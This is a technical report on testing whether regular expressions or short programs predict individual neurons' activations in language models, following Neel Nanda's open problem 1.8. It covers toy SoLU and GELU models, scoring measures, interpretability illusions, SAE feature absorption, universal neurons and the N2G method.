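# Testing whether a regular expression or short program predicts a language-model neuron's activations

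## The problem and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks by turning the numbers they learn in training into algorithms that a person can read. In a language model, the smallest parts researchers usually study are neurons. Each neuron outputs one number for every word or piece of a word in the text. Some neurons appear to follow simple rules. For example, one might output a high number on four-digit years and a number near zero everywhere else. A line or two of code should then predict the neuron's output from the text alone, and anyone with the model and enough text can check whether it does.

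In December 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had earlier worked at the AI company Anthropic, posed this question in a series of posts setting out 200 concrete open problems in the field, mainly for newcomers. Problem 1.8 begins: "Are there neurons whose behaviour can be matched by a regex or other code?" Nanda told anyone who thought so to "run it on a ton of text and compare the output", but he didn't specify a neuron, a standard for a match or an amount of text.

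Problem 1.8 appears under the heading "Understanding neurons" in Nanda's post on very small language models, with difficulty B and no asterisk. Difficulty runs from A to D. A beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. B problems are still open to beginners but take at least several weeks, C problems are harder or vaguer and might fill an internship of two or three months, and D problems are ambitious ideas that nobody has yet worked out. An asterisk marks a problem that Nanda found exciting, which he said was purely a matter of his own taste. Problems 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 all have one, and they mostly involve working out from a model's weights how a neuron's behaviour arises. Problem 1.8 requires only code that reproduces the behaviour, which may be why it has no asterisk, though Nanda gave no reason.

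### Tokens, neurons and regular expressions

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that normally has about 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, often including the space before it, while a rare word becomes several. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which splits into "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism". Numbers split irregularly, and 876543, for example, can become "87", "65" and "43". Anyone who writes a pattern in characters therefore has to map it onto tokens before comparing it with a neuron's activations.

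The models here are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and its layers add to that vector one after another. Each layer has two halves. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP, or feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are the neurons. For a neuron with input weights w and bias b, at a position whose vector is x, the formula is

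activation = σ(w · x + b)

Here w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so it measures how far x points in the direction w. The activation function σ, which is fixed, then pushes most negative values towards zero. The result is the neuron's activation at that token. A neuron fires at a token when its activation exceeds a threshold stated by the researcher.

Attention in these models covers only the current token and those before it, so a neuron's activation cannot depend on later tokens. A program that uses the next word to predict the activation uses information that could not have reached the neuron.

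A regular expression, or regex, is a compact notation for a set of strings, and most programming languages can use one to search text. In `\bloves? the\b`, the question mark makes the "s" optional and each `\b` matches the edge of a word. The pattern matches "love the" and "loves the", but not "gloves the" or "love them". Nanda's "or other code" also covers anything a short piece of software can compute, such as how many brackets are open at a given point, which is awkward or impossible for a plain regex. Here, "program" means any regex or code that predicts from the text alone where a neuron fires, or how strongly.

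### The models that Nanda supplied

Nanda also trained and released twelve toy language models to test, all transformers with one to four layers. Four have attention but no MLP, and so no neurons. The other eight can be used for problem 1.8. At each depth, one uses the GELU activation function and one uses SoLU. Their vectors have 512 entries, so each layer has 2,048 neurons by the usual rule of four per entry. Nanda trained all twelve models on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. Models of equal depth started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare the activation functions directly. He advised newcomers to begin with the Python because code is much more structured than prose. That structure also suits regexes. Every input needs a special token at its start, or the models are likely to break.

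GELU was a common choice in language models of the time. It multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, so large positive values pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones end up near zero. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, is the work of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who wanted neurons that were easier to interpret. It acts on a whole layer at once:

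SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the largest entries. Multiplying each neuron's input by its weight therefore shrinks a neuron's output when other neurons have similar or larger inputs. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single large input, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), stays nearly the same, while each input in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. This favours a model that gives a property of the text its own neuron over one that spreads the property across many.

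In blinded experiments, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models. On its own, SoLU made the models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a rescaling step, LayerNorm, after it, but they suspected that this step allows spread-out properties to return at low activations, where they are even harder to see. Nanda, one of the co-authors, later said that the experiment showed more convincingly that the neurons react strongly to the property in question than that they react to nothing else. This reservation bears directly on problem 1.8.

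SoLU also complicates the test. In a GELU model, the formula above gives a neuron's activation from that neuron's weights alone, but in a SoLU model the result also depends on every other neuron in the layer, first through the softmax and again through the rescaling. The tester must therefore specify which value counts as the activation. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the value before the rescaling, as did Nanda, with some doubt.

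Nanda built Neuroscope, a website with a page for each neuron in a range of models, to help people find neurons worth testing. Each page shows the neuron's top examples, the 20 texts on which its activation is highest. For example, neuron 456 of the one-layer SoLU model activates on "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. The regex given earlier would be a reasonable first program for this neuron, but it could easily be wrong. The pattern isn't limited to craft blogs, and the top examples can't show how the neuron responds to "love the" in a film review. Nanda calls top examples weak evidence for this sort of reason, and cites work in which different collections of text each produced a clear but different pattern for the same neuron. A program therefore needs to be tested on a large amount of text.

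People still download the one-layer SoLU model. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for Nanda's *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code* showed 23,007 downloads in a month. Neuroscope is more dated and, as *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) notes, does not cover newer models. Neuronpedia, a public site, is a closer match to current needs. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models on 9 November 2026.

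Newer models also depart from the simple formula. Llama, OLMo and Gemma, three widely used model families, have gated neurons, which multiply two quantities:

activation = σ(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x)

Each factor can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations of signs, and each may have its own pattern. Gerstner and Schütze examined one such neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Both factors were negative about 17% of the time, and the strongest of these activations came where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". When both factors were positive, the product was also positive and often larger, but they found no obvious pattern. A list of the highest activations would therefore have missed the "again" cases. A program for a neuron like this has to predict the signs of both factors, which programs for the toy models do not have to do.

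### Why start with small models

Nanda acknowledged that the aim is to understand large models, and he thought studying toy models could help mainly because mechanisms can recur across sizes. Researchers had found induction heads, attention components that detect and continue repeated sequences, in two-layer models and then in every larger model they examined. Nanda also expected, with less confidence, that practice on small models would teach people which methods work.

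MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but Nanda remarked that at the end of 2022 nobody had yet published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron. Neurons are easiest to understand in a one-layer model, where their output feeds straight into the scores for the next token and no later layer uses it, so a researcher can inspect what goes in and what comes out. He guessed that enough of the lessons would carry over to larger models to justify a good deal of work, provided that people tested whether they did.

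### What a program adds to a description

People usually describe neurons in sentences, such as "fires on 'the' after 'love' on craft blogs". To compare that description with the neuron, somebody has to decide where in the text it applies, and two readers will disagree about what counts as a craft blog. A language model can make these decisions instead, an approach that OpenAI introduced in 2023. This takes computation for every token, and a wrong prediction may come from the description or from the model's interpretation of it.

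A program fixes its predictions in advance and always gives the same answer for the same text. It takes almost no compute per token, so a tester can run it over millions of tokens, including the great majority on which the neuron does not fire. Its errors are also easy to count. If the program answers yes or no, it can only be wrong by matching a token on which the neuron does not fire or by missing one on which it does. Counting these errors and the correct matches gives measures of fit such as precision and recall, and anyone can check a disputed case by looking up the token in its text.

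However, short programs can express fewer concepts than sentences can. For example, nobody has a short regex that detects sarcasm. Sentences have limits too. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledges that some neurons may be too complex to describe briefly, or may represent concepts that people have no word for.

### Neurons with several meanings

Much of that complexity comes from polysemantic neurons, which fire on several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A regex for citations might be right nearly every time it matched and still miss most of that neuron's firings. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes such neurons as widespread in large language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties of text than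 it has neurons, and so gives each property a combination of neurons instead of one to itself. In a later post of the series, Nanda asked whether any neuron has a single meaning over its whole range of activations. He expected that the best way to find out would be an automated check, using something like a regex or a code parser.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate the concepts that are mixed together in individual neurons. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many more directions than there are neurons, with only a few active at any one token. These directions, called SAE features, are usually easier to describe than neurons. A single SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out. Since a feature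 also outputs one number per token, a tester can compare a program with it in the same way as with a neuron.

Gerstner and Schütze cite criticism of both neurons and SAEs, including recent studies in which SAEs did not always beat simpler methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, so it is still reasonable to study what individual neurons respond to, even with SAEs available.

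### The state of the problem

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the series saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, partly because it left out SAEs. People kept using it. A public tracking sheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, has one column for finished work on each problem and another for work in progress. In a copy from September 2025, both columns are blank for problem 1.8, although the next row has an entry from May 2025. A second version of the table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also listed nothing for problem 1.8 in March 2026.

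The blanks are misleading because the sheet depends on people reporting their own work, and later research did much of what the problem asks without being recorded there. Nanda co-wrote two of the papers, both listed in the documentation of TransformerLens, the software library through which he distributes the toy models. *N2G* builds patterns for neurons automatically, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* starts from a known property of the text and searches for the neurons that track it.

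## Writing a program for one neuron and scoring it

To run code on a lot of text and compare it with a neuron, as Nanda suggested, a tester can follow these steps:

1. Pick a candidate neuron from its top examples, such as the "love the" neuron described earlier.
2. Write a program for the apparent pattern, after also looking at texts on which the neuron activates more weakly.
3. Convert the program's matches, which are stretches of characters, into a yes or no for each token.
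4. Run the model on text that played no part in writing the program, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
5. Choose the threshold for firing.
6. Score the program against the neuron.
7. Read a sample of the errors in context, including both false matches and missed firings.
8. Revise the program.
9. Score the revised program on fresh text.

The program should be scored on fresh text because a long enough list of exceptions could correct every mistake it makes on the text used to write it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that explanations in words should likewise not be tested on the data that produced them. The simplest way to keep the data separate is to split the collection by whole documents at the start and leave one part unused until the end. Splitting by token would put text from the same web page in both parts.

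The amount of text needed depends on how often the neuron fires. A neuron that fires once every 500 tokens fires 2,000 times per million tokens, which is plenty. One that fires once every 100,000 tokens fires only about ten times, and whether the program catches five or eight of those firings is a matter of chance.

Before writing an elaborate program, it helps to check whether the neuron's activations depend on context. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI tested this for SAE features in GPT-2 by placing a token that activates the feature among 19 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. If the feature still fires in most of these sequences, it responds to the token alone, and a list of tokens can serve as the program. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's earlier layers behaved this way.

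### From characters to tokens

Most tokenizers can return the characters each token covers, so regex matches are easy to convert to token labels once the tester has decided which token in a match should count. For "love the", the natural choice is the token containing the last character, since the model's activations at "love" can't depend on the word that follows. If the neuron fires only on "the", labelling both tokens would add a false positive on "love" to every correct match.

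A smaller problem with the regex given earlier, `\bloves? the\b`, is that its final `\b` checks the character after "the", which belongs to the next token. When the tokenizer splits a rare word that begins with "the", the first piece can be the same token as the ordinary word. The regex then distinguishes the two using text that isn't available to the neuron. It is fairer to drop the final `\b` and require the match to end where a token ends.

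Spaces and capitals also cause errors. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) notes that a common word often has four tokens, one for each combination of capital letter and leading space. For "on", the four separate tokens are " on", " On", "on" and "On". A tester who looks only for the token "on" misses nearly every use of the word in prose, where a space comes before it. Searching the text for the characters `on` also matches "money" and "station". The pattern `\bon\b` avoids both mistakes but misses "On" at the start of a sentence.

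A neuron may also respond differently to different forms of a word. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations of single-word neurons by whether the string was a whole word, began a longer word or came inside one. Some neurons that were otherwise near duplicates responded differently to these variants, so it is worth scoring each form separately before merging them into one pattern.

They also found neurons that respond to the previous token, including one that fires when that token contains a comma. A program that marked the comma itself would be off by one position almost every time. When an obvious pattern scores near zero, shifting the labels by one token is a quick check for this error.

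### Measures of fit

Precision, recall and F1 treat the neuron as either on or off, so they need a threshold. Zero is the obvious choice for a GELU neuron, but it counts many tiny positive activations as firings. Alternatives include a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, or the value that only the top 1% of tokens exceed. Oikarinen and colleagues used percentiles and noted that it is hard to find one threshold that works well for all neurons. The tester should choose the threshold before looking at the test text, because adjusting it afterwards also fits it to that text. Scoring at two or three thresholds also shows whether the match holds only for strong activations.

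Suppose that in a test text of 1,000,000 tokens, the neuron fires on 2,000 tokens and the program matches 2,500, with 1,600 tokens in common. The program therefore makes 900 false matches and misses 400 firings. On the remaining 997,100 tokens, neither the neuron fires nor the program matches.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | shared tokens ÷ program's matches | 1,600 ÷ 2,500 = 0.64 |
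| Recall | shared tokens ÷ neuron's firings | 1,600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.71 |
| Correlation | covariance of program and neuron ÷ product of their standard deviations | 0.71 |
| Reduction in variance | share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the program's label is known | 0.51 |
| Accuracy | share of all tokens on which program and neuron agree | 99.87% |

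The values for correlation and reduction in variance were calculated with firing coded as 1 and not firing as 0. If activations were recorded, both measures can use the activation values instead.

Accuracy is the least informative result in the table, although it looks like the best. The neuron is off on 99.80% of tokens, so a program that never matched anything would still be 99.80% accurate.

A program can easily score high on precision or recall alone and still predict a neuron poorly. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Matching every "stop" would give perfect recall but poor precision. If the program matched "stop" only after "don't", it would have perfect precision but miss every case with "won't".

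Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for these two faults. They started with labels that described a unit well, deleted half of the positive ones at random, and checked whether the score fell. Then they restored the labels, added about as many false positives as there were real ones, and checked again. On average across their experiments, deleting labels lowered precision for only 46% of units, and adding false ones never lowered recall. Five measures passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union. Intersection over union divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens in either group, which gives 0.55 in the example. It always ranks programs in the same order as F1.

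F1 still doesn't account for how strongly the neuron fires, so missing an activation just above the threshold lowers it as much as missing the strongest one in the collection. F1 also depends on how the tester sampled the text. Suppose that, to save effort, the tester keeps all 2,000 firings from the example but only a random 2,000 of the other 998,000 tokens. About two of the 900 false matches remain. Precision rises from 0.64 to more than 0.99 and F1 from 0.71 to 0.89, with no change to the program. Correlation rises too, to 0.82. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passed the false-label test on uniformly sampled text but failed it when half the sample came from the highest activations. Running a program takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to sample this way.

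Correlation has the advantage of using the strength of each activation. Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units whose function was already known, such as those in a model's final layer, and found that correlation was best at separating right descriptions from wrong ones. It averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.81 for F1. However, a few very large activations can dominate a correlation, so a program that predicts those can score well while missing many weaker ones.

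Reduction in variance is the measure Gurnee and colleagues used for several hundred automated tests. If β is the share of tokens that the program matches, the formula is

reduction in variance = 1 − [(1 − β) × Var(activation | no match) + β × Var(activation | match)] ÷ Var(activation)

The square brackets contain the variance that remains within the two groups after the program sorts the tokens. For a yes-or-no program, the result equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.71 gives 0.51. Squaring removes the sign, so a program that matches where the activation is unusually low can score as well as one that matches where it is high.

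This measure can also give a middling score to a program that identifies exactly when a neuron fires. Suppose the neuron outputs zero except when it fires, and the standard deviation of its firing strengths equals their mean. If firing is rare, the program reduces variance by only about 0.5, because a yes-or-no output cannot predict the strength. A rough match can also score 0.5, so precision and recall are needed to distinguish the two. Reporting the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives lets readers calculate the yes-or-no measures.

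### Why top examples are not enough

In the invented example, a page with the 20 strongest texts would show about 1% of the neuron's firings. Weaker firings may follow a broader version of the pattern, or a different pattern. When EleutherAI had a language model describe SAE features from their top examples alone, the descriptions were too narrow and predicted weaker activations poorly. Examples drawn from the whole range of activations gave better descriptions. A person writing a regex from only the top 20 texts is likely to make it too narrow as well.

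The choice of text also matters. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much it can change a neuron's apparent meaning. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, the researchers took a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and treated each position as a neuron. These are not MLP neurons, but the method of reading their top examples is the same.

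The top sentences for neuron 221 on Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from the novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list on its own suggested a clear interpretation, but a regex written from any one of them would have failed on the other two.

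To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

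The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets), and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. But the gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be due to chance. The result for random directions is more worrying for anyone who starts from top examples, because random directions showed a clear pattern just as often as neurons did.

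Bolukbasi and colleagues offered three causes. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so their top sentences come from different regions. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns easily. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56. Still, some patterns held across collections. Within any one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs, and for 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four collections.

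The figure for random directions may not carry over to the toy models. BERT's final vectors summarise whole sentences, whereas an MLP neuron has its own activation function and, in a SoLU model, some pressure to represent one thing. The advice to test on several collections still applies, and newer work supports it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of SAE features on four collections of text. In one model, the average correlation between predicted and real activations stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, but the scores of individual features varied widely. The ten best features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict, although both collections consist largely of general web text. Even two random draws from the same collection gave unrelated rankings. Language models wrote and scored the descriptions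 in that study, which adds noise that a fixed program avoids. A program's score still depends on the text, though, so it is worth repeating the test on several draws and reporting the spread.

For the toy models, the obvious division is between web text and Python, the two parts of their training data. The word "import" begins many lines of Python and also appears in news about trade. If a neuron's top 20 texts are all code, they don't show how it responds to the word in news. A pooled score can hide the difference. The program in the invented example might have a precision of 0.90 on 1,500 matches in Python and 0.25 on 1,000 matches in web text, and its pooled precision would still be 0.64. Nanda listed a version of this check as problem 6.37 (difficulty A), which is to find neurons in the toy models that seem to have one meaning on Python or web text alone but several when the two are combined.

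### Learning from the errors

Errors that look like noise in a score can follow a pattern. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAE features against the first letter of a token, a property that code can label unambiguously. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the model's activations, and then took the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's.

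In layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on " short", even though the probe detected the S there and the model could spell the word. Another feature, 1085, fired on " short" and other forms of that word. Its direction had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as 6510's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that component. When Chanin and colleagues switched features off one at a time, they found that the model relied on 1085 to spell this token.

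They call this absorption and attribute it to training, which rewards an SAE for using few features at once. Every "short" starts with S, so one feature can represent both facts and the SAE doesn't need to activate a second. In a simulation with four artificial properties, the SAE recovered all four correctly when they occurred independently. When one property occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general property stopped firing where both were present.

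A tester who wrote a regex for feature 6510 could discover the same gap. Applied to single tokens, `^ ?[sS]` matches " short", but the feature does not fire there, so the match is false. Counting the false matches for each token would put " short" near the top of the list if the word were common in the text, whereas random errors would be spread over many words. The tester could then exclude "short" and score the new regex on fresh text. Chanin and colleagues treat the feature as the predictor and the letter as the truth, so their recall is the regex's precision, but F1 is the same either way.

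Other errors have a simpler explanation, such as the program ignoring case. In layer 0, one feature fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A case-insensitive program would produce many false matches for either feature, and making it case-sensitive would remove most of them. If every new batch of text requires more exceptions, the original pattern was probably wrong.

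Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends their first-letter test to families of concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But in some very sparse SAEs, the best features for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other feature absorbed the rest. Those SAEs had no feature for the letter. A missed word therefore doesn't prove absorption, and the tester has to check whether another feature fires on the word instead.

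Ordinary neurons are not trained with an SAE's sparsity penalty, so these results are not evidence that neurons have the same gaps. SoLU might produce similar gaps, since it lets strongly activated neurons suppress others in the same layer. A neuron for words starting with S could then have a low activation on "short" because a neuron for "short" suppressed it. A tester could check this by comparing the neuron's values before and after SoLU on the false matches. A high value before and a low value after would mean that the neuron detected the pattern but other neurons suppressed it.

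## Testing many neurons at once with hand-written tests and automatically built patterns

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, too many for anyone to write and revise a program for each. Researchers have reduced the work either by writing one set of tests and running it on every neuron, or by having software build a pattern from each neuron's activations.

### Hand-written tests in GPT-2

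Gurnee and colleagues, who included Nanda, inspected many GPT-2 neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred tests, each of which labels every token yes or no. Some labels depend only on the token, such as whether it is all in capitals or contains a digit. Others come from spaCy, a software package that labels each word's part of speech, its grammatical role and features such as verb form. They scored each test against each neuron by reduction in variance, and sorted the neurons into families:

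| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are (first layer = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly layers 0 and 1 |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subgroup of the single-word neurons |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Mostly layers 0–2 |
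| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar | Throughout the model |
| Topic | Subjects or places, such as Japan or Canada | No pattern reported |

Single-word neurons were the most common. Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters, and several letters had more than one neuron. An alphabet neuron activates more strongly on its letter alone than on a word that starts with that letter, so a yes-or-no regex would miss part of its behaviour. A better program would return a higher number for the letter alone than for the word.

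After noticing the comma neuron described earlier, the researchers reran the single-word tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more previous-token neurons. For position neurons, they measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a token's position reduces uncertainty about the activation. The activations of these neurons follow a variety of curves over the length of a text, so a single yes-or-no label would fit them badly.

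The syntax tests rely on spaCy's labels, which come from a trained model that also uses later words. Those words cannot affect the neuron's activation on the current word. In "the old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but only the words after it make that clear. A syntax test can therefore disagree with a neuron that makes the best possible use of the text so far.

This approach mostly failed for topic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues labelled text by its source within the Pile, such as medical abstracts, and by topics they named by hand after a statistical model had grouped the text. They called this a best attempt and said it left many interpretable neurons unclassified.

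It is hard to tell from this study how common good matches are. The researchers used 100 million tokens of the Pile to compare neurons between models, but do not say how much text they used for the tests. They describe the families qualitatively and do not say how many neurons reached a particular score.

The neurons were also a selected group, because the families describe only neurons that recur across copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues had five such copies of each GPT-2 model. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got when they replaced the other copies' neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. About 1.2% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4.2% in GPT-2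 small met this standard.

Programs probably fit the remaining neurons less well. Before the activation function, a universal neuron's value is usually negative with occasional large positive spikes, as expected of a neuron that detects something specific. The values of other neurons are usually distributed roughly in a bell curve, with no clear division between on and off.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens but didn't test any programs. They found that 5.7% of neurons were universal at the same threshold, 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6, so the share depends heavily on the cut-off. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially. They report that zeroing all the other neurons changed the predictions little, which is surprising since those make up about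 94% of the total. If this result holds up, the small group of neurons that suits hand-written tests affects the model's predictions more than its size suggests.

Neurons in later layers can be harder to predict with a program. Gurnee and colleagues also ran their tests on each neuron's output weights, which determine the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers had a clear effect on particular kinds of token. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Neurons that lower the probability of years fire far more often when the next token is a year, and the researchers suspect that they fire when a year is plausible but not certain. A program for such a neuron would have to judge from the preceding text whether a year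 is likely to follow, which is much harder than recognising one.

### Programs that calculate probabilities

Some kinds of text are recognisable only over several tokens. "CAT" could be an animal in capitals or part of a DNA sequence. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, handled this by writing programs that compare probabilities. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons at Anthropic and trained an SAE on it that had 4,096 features. For four of these features, they wrote what they call a proxy, which calculates

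score = log [P(string | context) ÷ P(string)]

Here the context is DNA, Arabic script, Hebrew script or base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. The score is positive if the string is more probable in that context than in the data as a whole. To estimate P(string), the program multiplies the frequencies of the string's tokens. For DNA, it gives each of the letters A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4. For base64, it gives each of the 64 permitted characters a probability of 1/64 and any other character 10⁻¹⁰, which practically rules out any string containing one.

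Suppose a string of eight DNA letters splits into tokens whose frequencies multiply to one in a billion. Its probability as DNA is (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. Dividing the DNA probability by the token probability gives about 15,000, whose natural logarithm is about 9.6, so the program labels the string as DNA.

For Arabic and Hebrew, the program checks whether the characters belong to the ranges that the Unicode standard reserves for each script. Bayes' rule then gives

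P(string | Arabic) = P(Arabic | string) × P(string) ÷ P(Arabic)

Substituting this into the score cancels P(string) and leaves log [P(Arabic | string) ÷ P(Arabic)]. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string entirely in Arabic characters scores about 6.6. In all four cases, the program scores strings of different lengths that end at the current token and keeps the highest score.

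| Proxy | Correlation with the SAE feature | Main disagreement | Neuron most correlated with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences with spaces or punctuation | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | The feature misses some tokens, including the prefix "al-" | Responds to a mix of non-English languages |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | The feature may miss tokens that hold only the first part of a character | The same neuron as for Arabic (correlation 0.10) |
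| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also matches hexadecimal numbers | Also responds to code, HTML and web addresses (correlation 0.18) |

The two correlations in the last column are between the neuron and the feature. Bricken and colleagues do not report how well the proxies predict any neuron, so they did not test problem 1.8 on neurons directly. But they searched the neurons' top examples and found no Hebrew, and a single Arabic text among the top 20 of one neuron. A neuron in this model is therefore unlikely to match either script well.

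For the features, this is close to the test Nanda described. The Arabic correlation covers about 40 million tokens, not just top examples. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at activations above 5, so nearly all of the activations on other tokens were weak.

The disagreements also show that a flawed program can cause a low score. When Bricken and colleagues looked at random cases in which the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. For example, it fired on "TGG AGT", which the proxy didn't match because of the space. Allowing for spaces would probably raise the correlation above 0.80. The gaps in the Arabic feature resemble absorption, because a separate Arabic feature fired on exactly the uses of "al-" that the main one missed.

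Bricken and colleagues say they chose these four features because they are easy to analyse, and that a similar program for text about fantasy games would be difficult to write. An annotator rated the interpretability of these kinds of features and of neurons in the same model, without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The model used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a base64 neuron in a model that used SoLU instead, so base64 would be a sensible pattern to try on Nanda's toy models.

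### Patterns built from a neuron's own activations

A hand-written test can only find patterns that somebody has thought of. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, removed this limit with N2G, a method that builds a pattern for each neuron from its top examples. Applied to the "love the" neuron described earlier, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Cut the context.** In each top example, N2G finds the token with the highest activation, here " the". It starts from that token alone and adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half what it was in the full text. The result might be just " love the".
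2. **Find the tokens that matter.** N2G replaces each remaining token with a meaningless padding token and runs the model again. If the activation on " the" falls sharply without " love", then " love" matters.
3. **Substitute similar tokens.** DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, suggests replacements for each important token. N2G keeps those that leave the activation at least half as high. It might accept " adore the" and reject " near the".
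4. **Store the patterns in a tree.** Each pattern starts with the token on which the neuron fires and runs backwards through the text. Tokens that matter are stored as they are, and the rest become wildcards. The end of each path holds the activation as a fraction of the neuron's maximum.

To predict the activation at a token in new text, N2G looks for that token at the top of the tree, then moves down the tree as it reads the text backwards. If the text matches one or more complete paths, N2G predicts the highest activation stored on them. Otherwise it predicts zero. The tree is therefore a program in this report's sense, equivalent to a list of short regexes over tokens, each with a stored activation.

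Foote and colleagues built a tree for every neuron in a six-layer SoLU model, which has 3,072 neurons per layer. This took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4, a modest GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. They used N2G to build each tree from ten of the neuron's top 20 texts and tested the tree on the other ten, counting the neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum.

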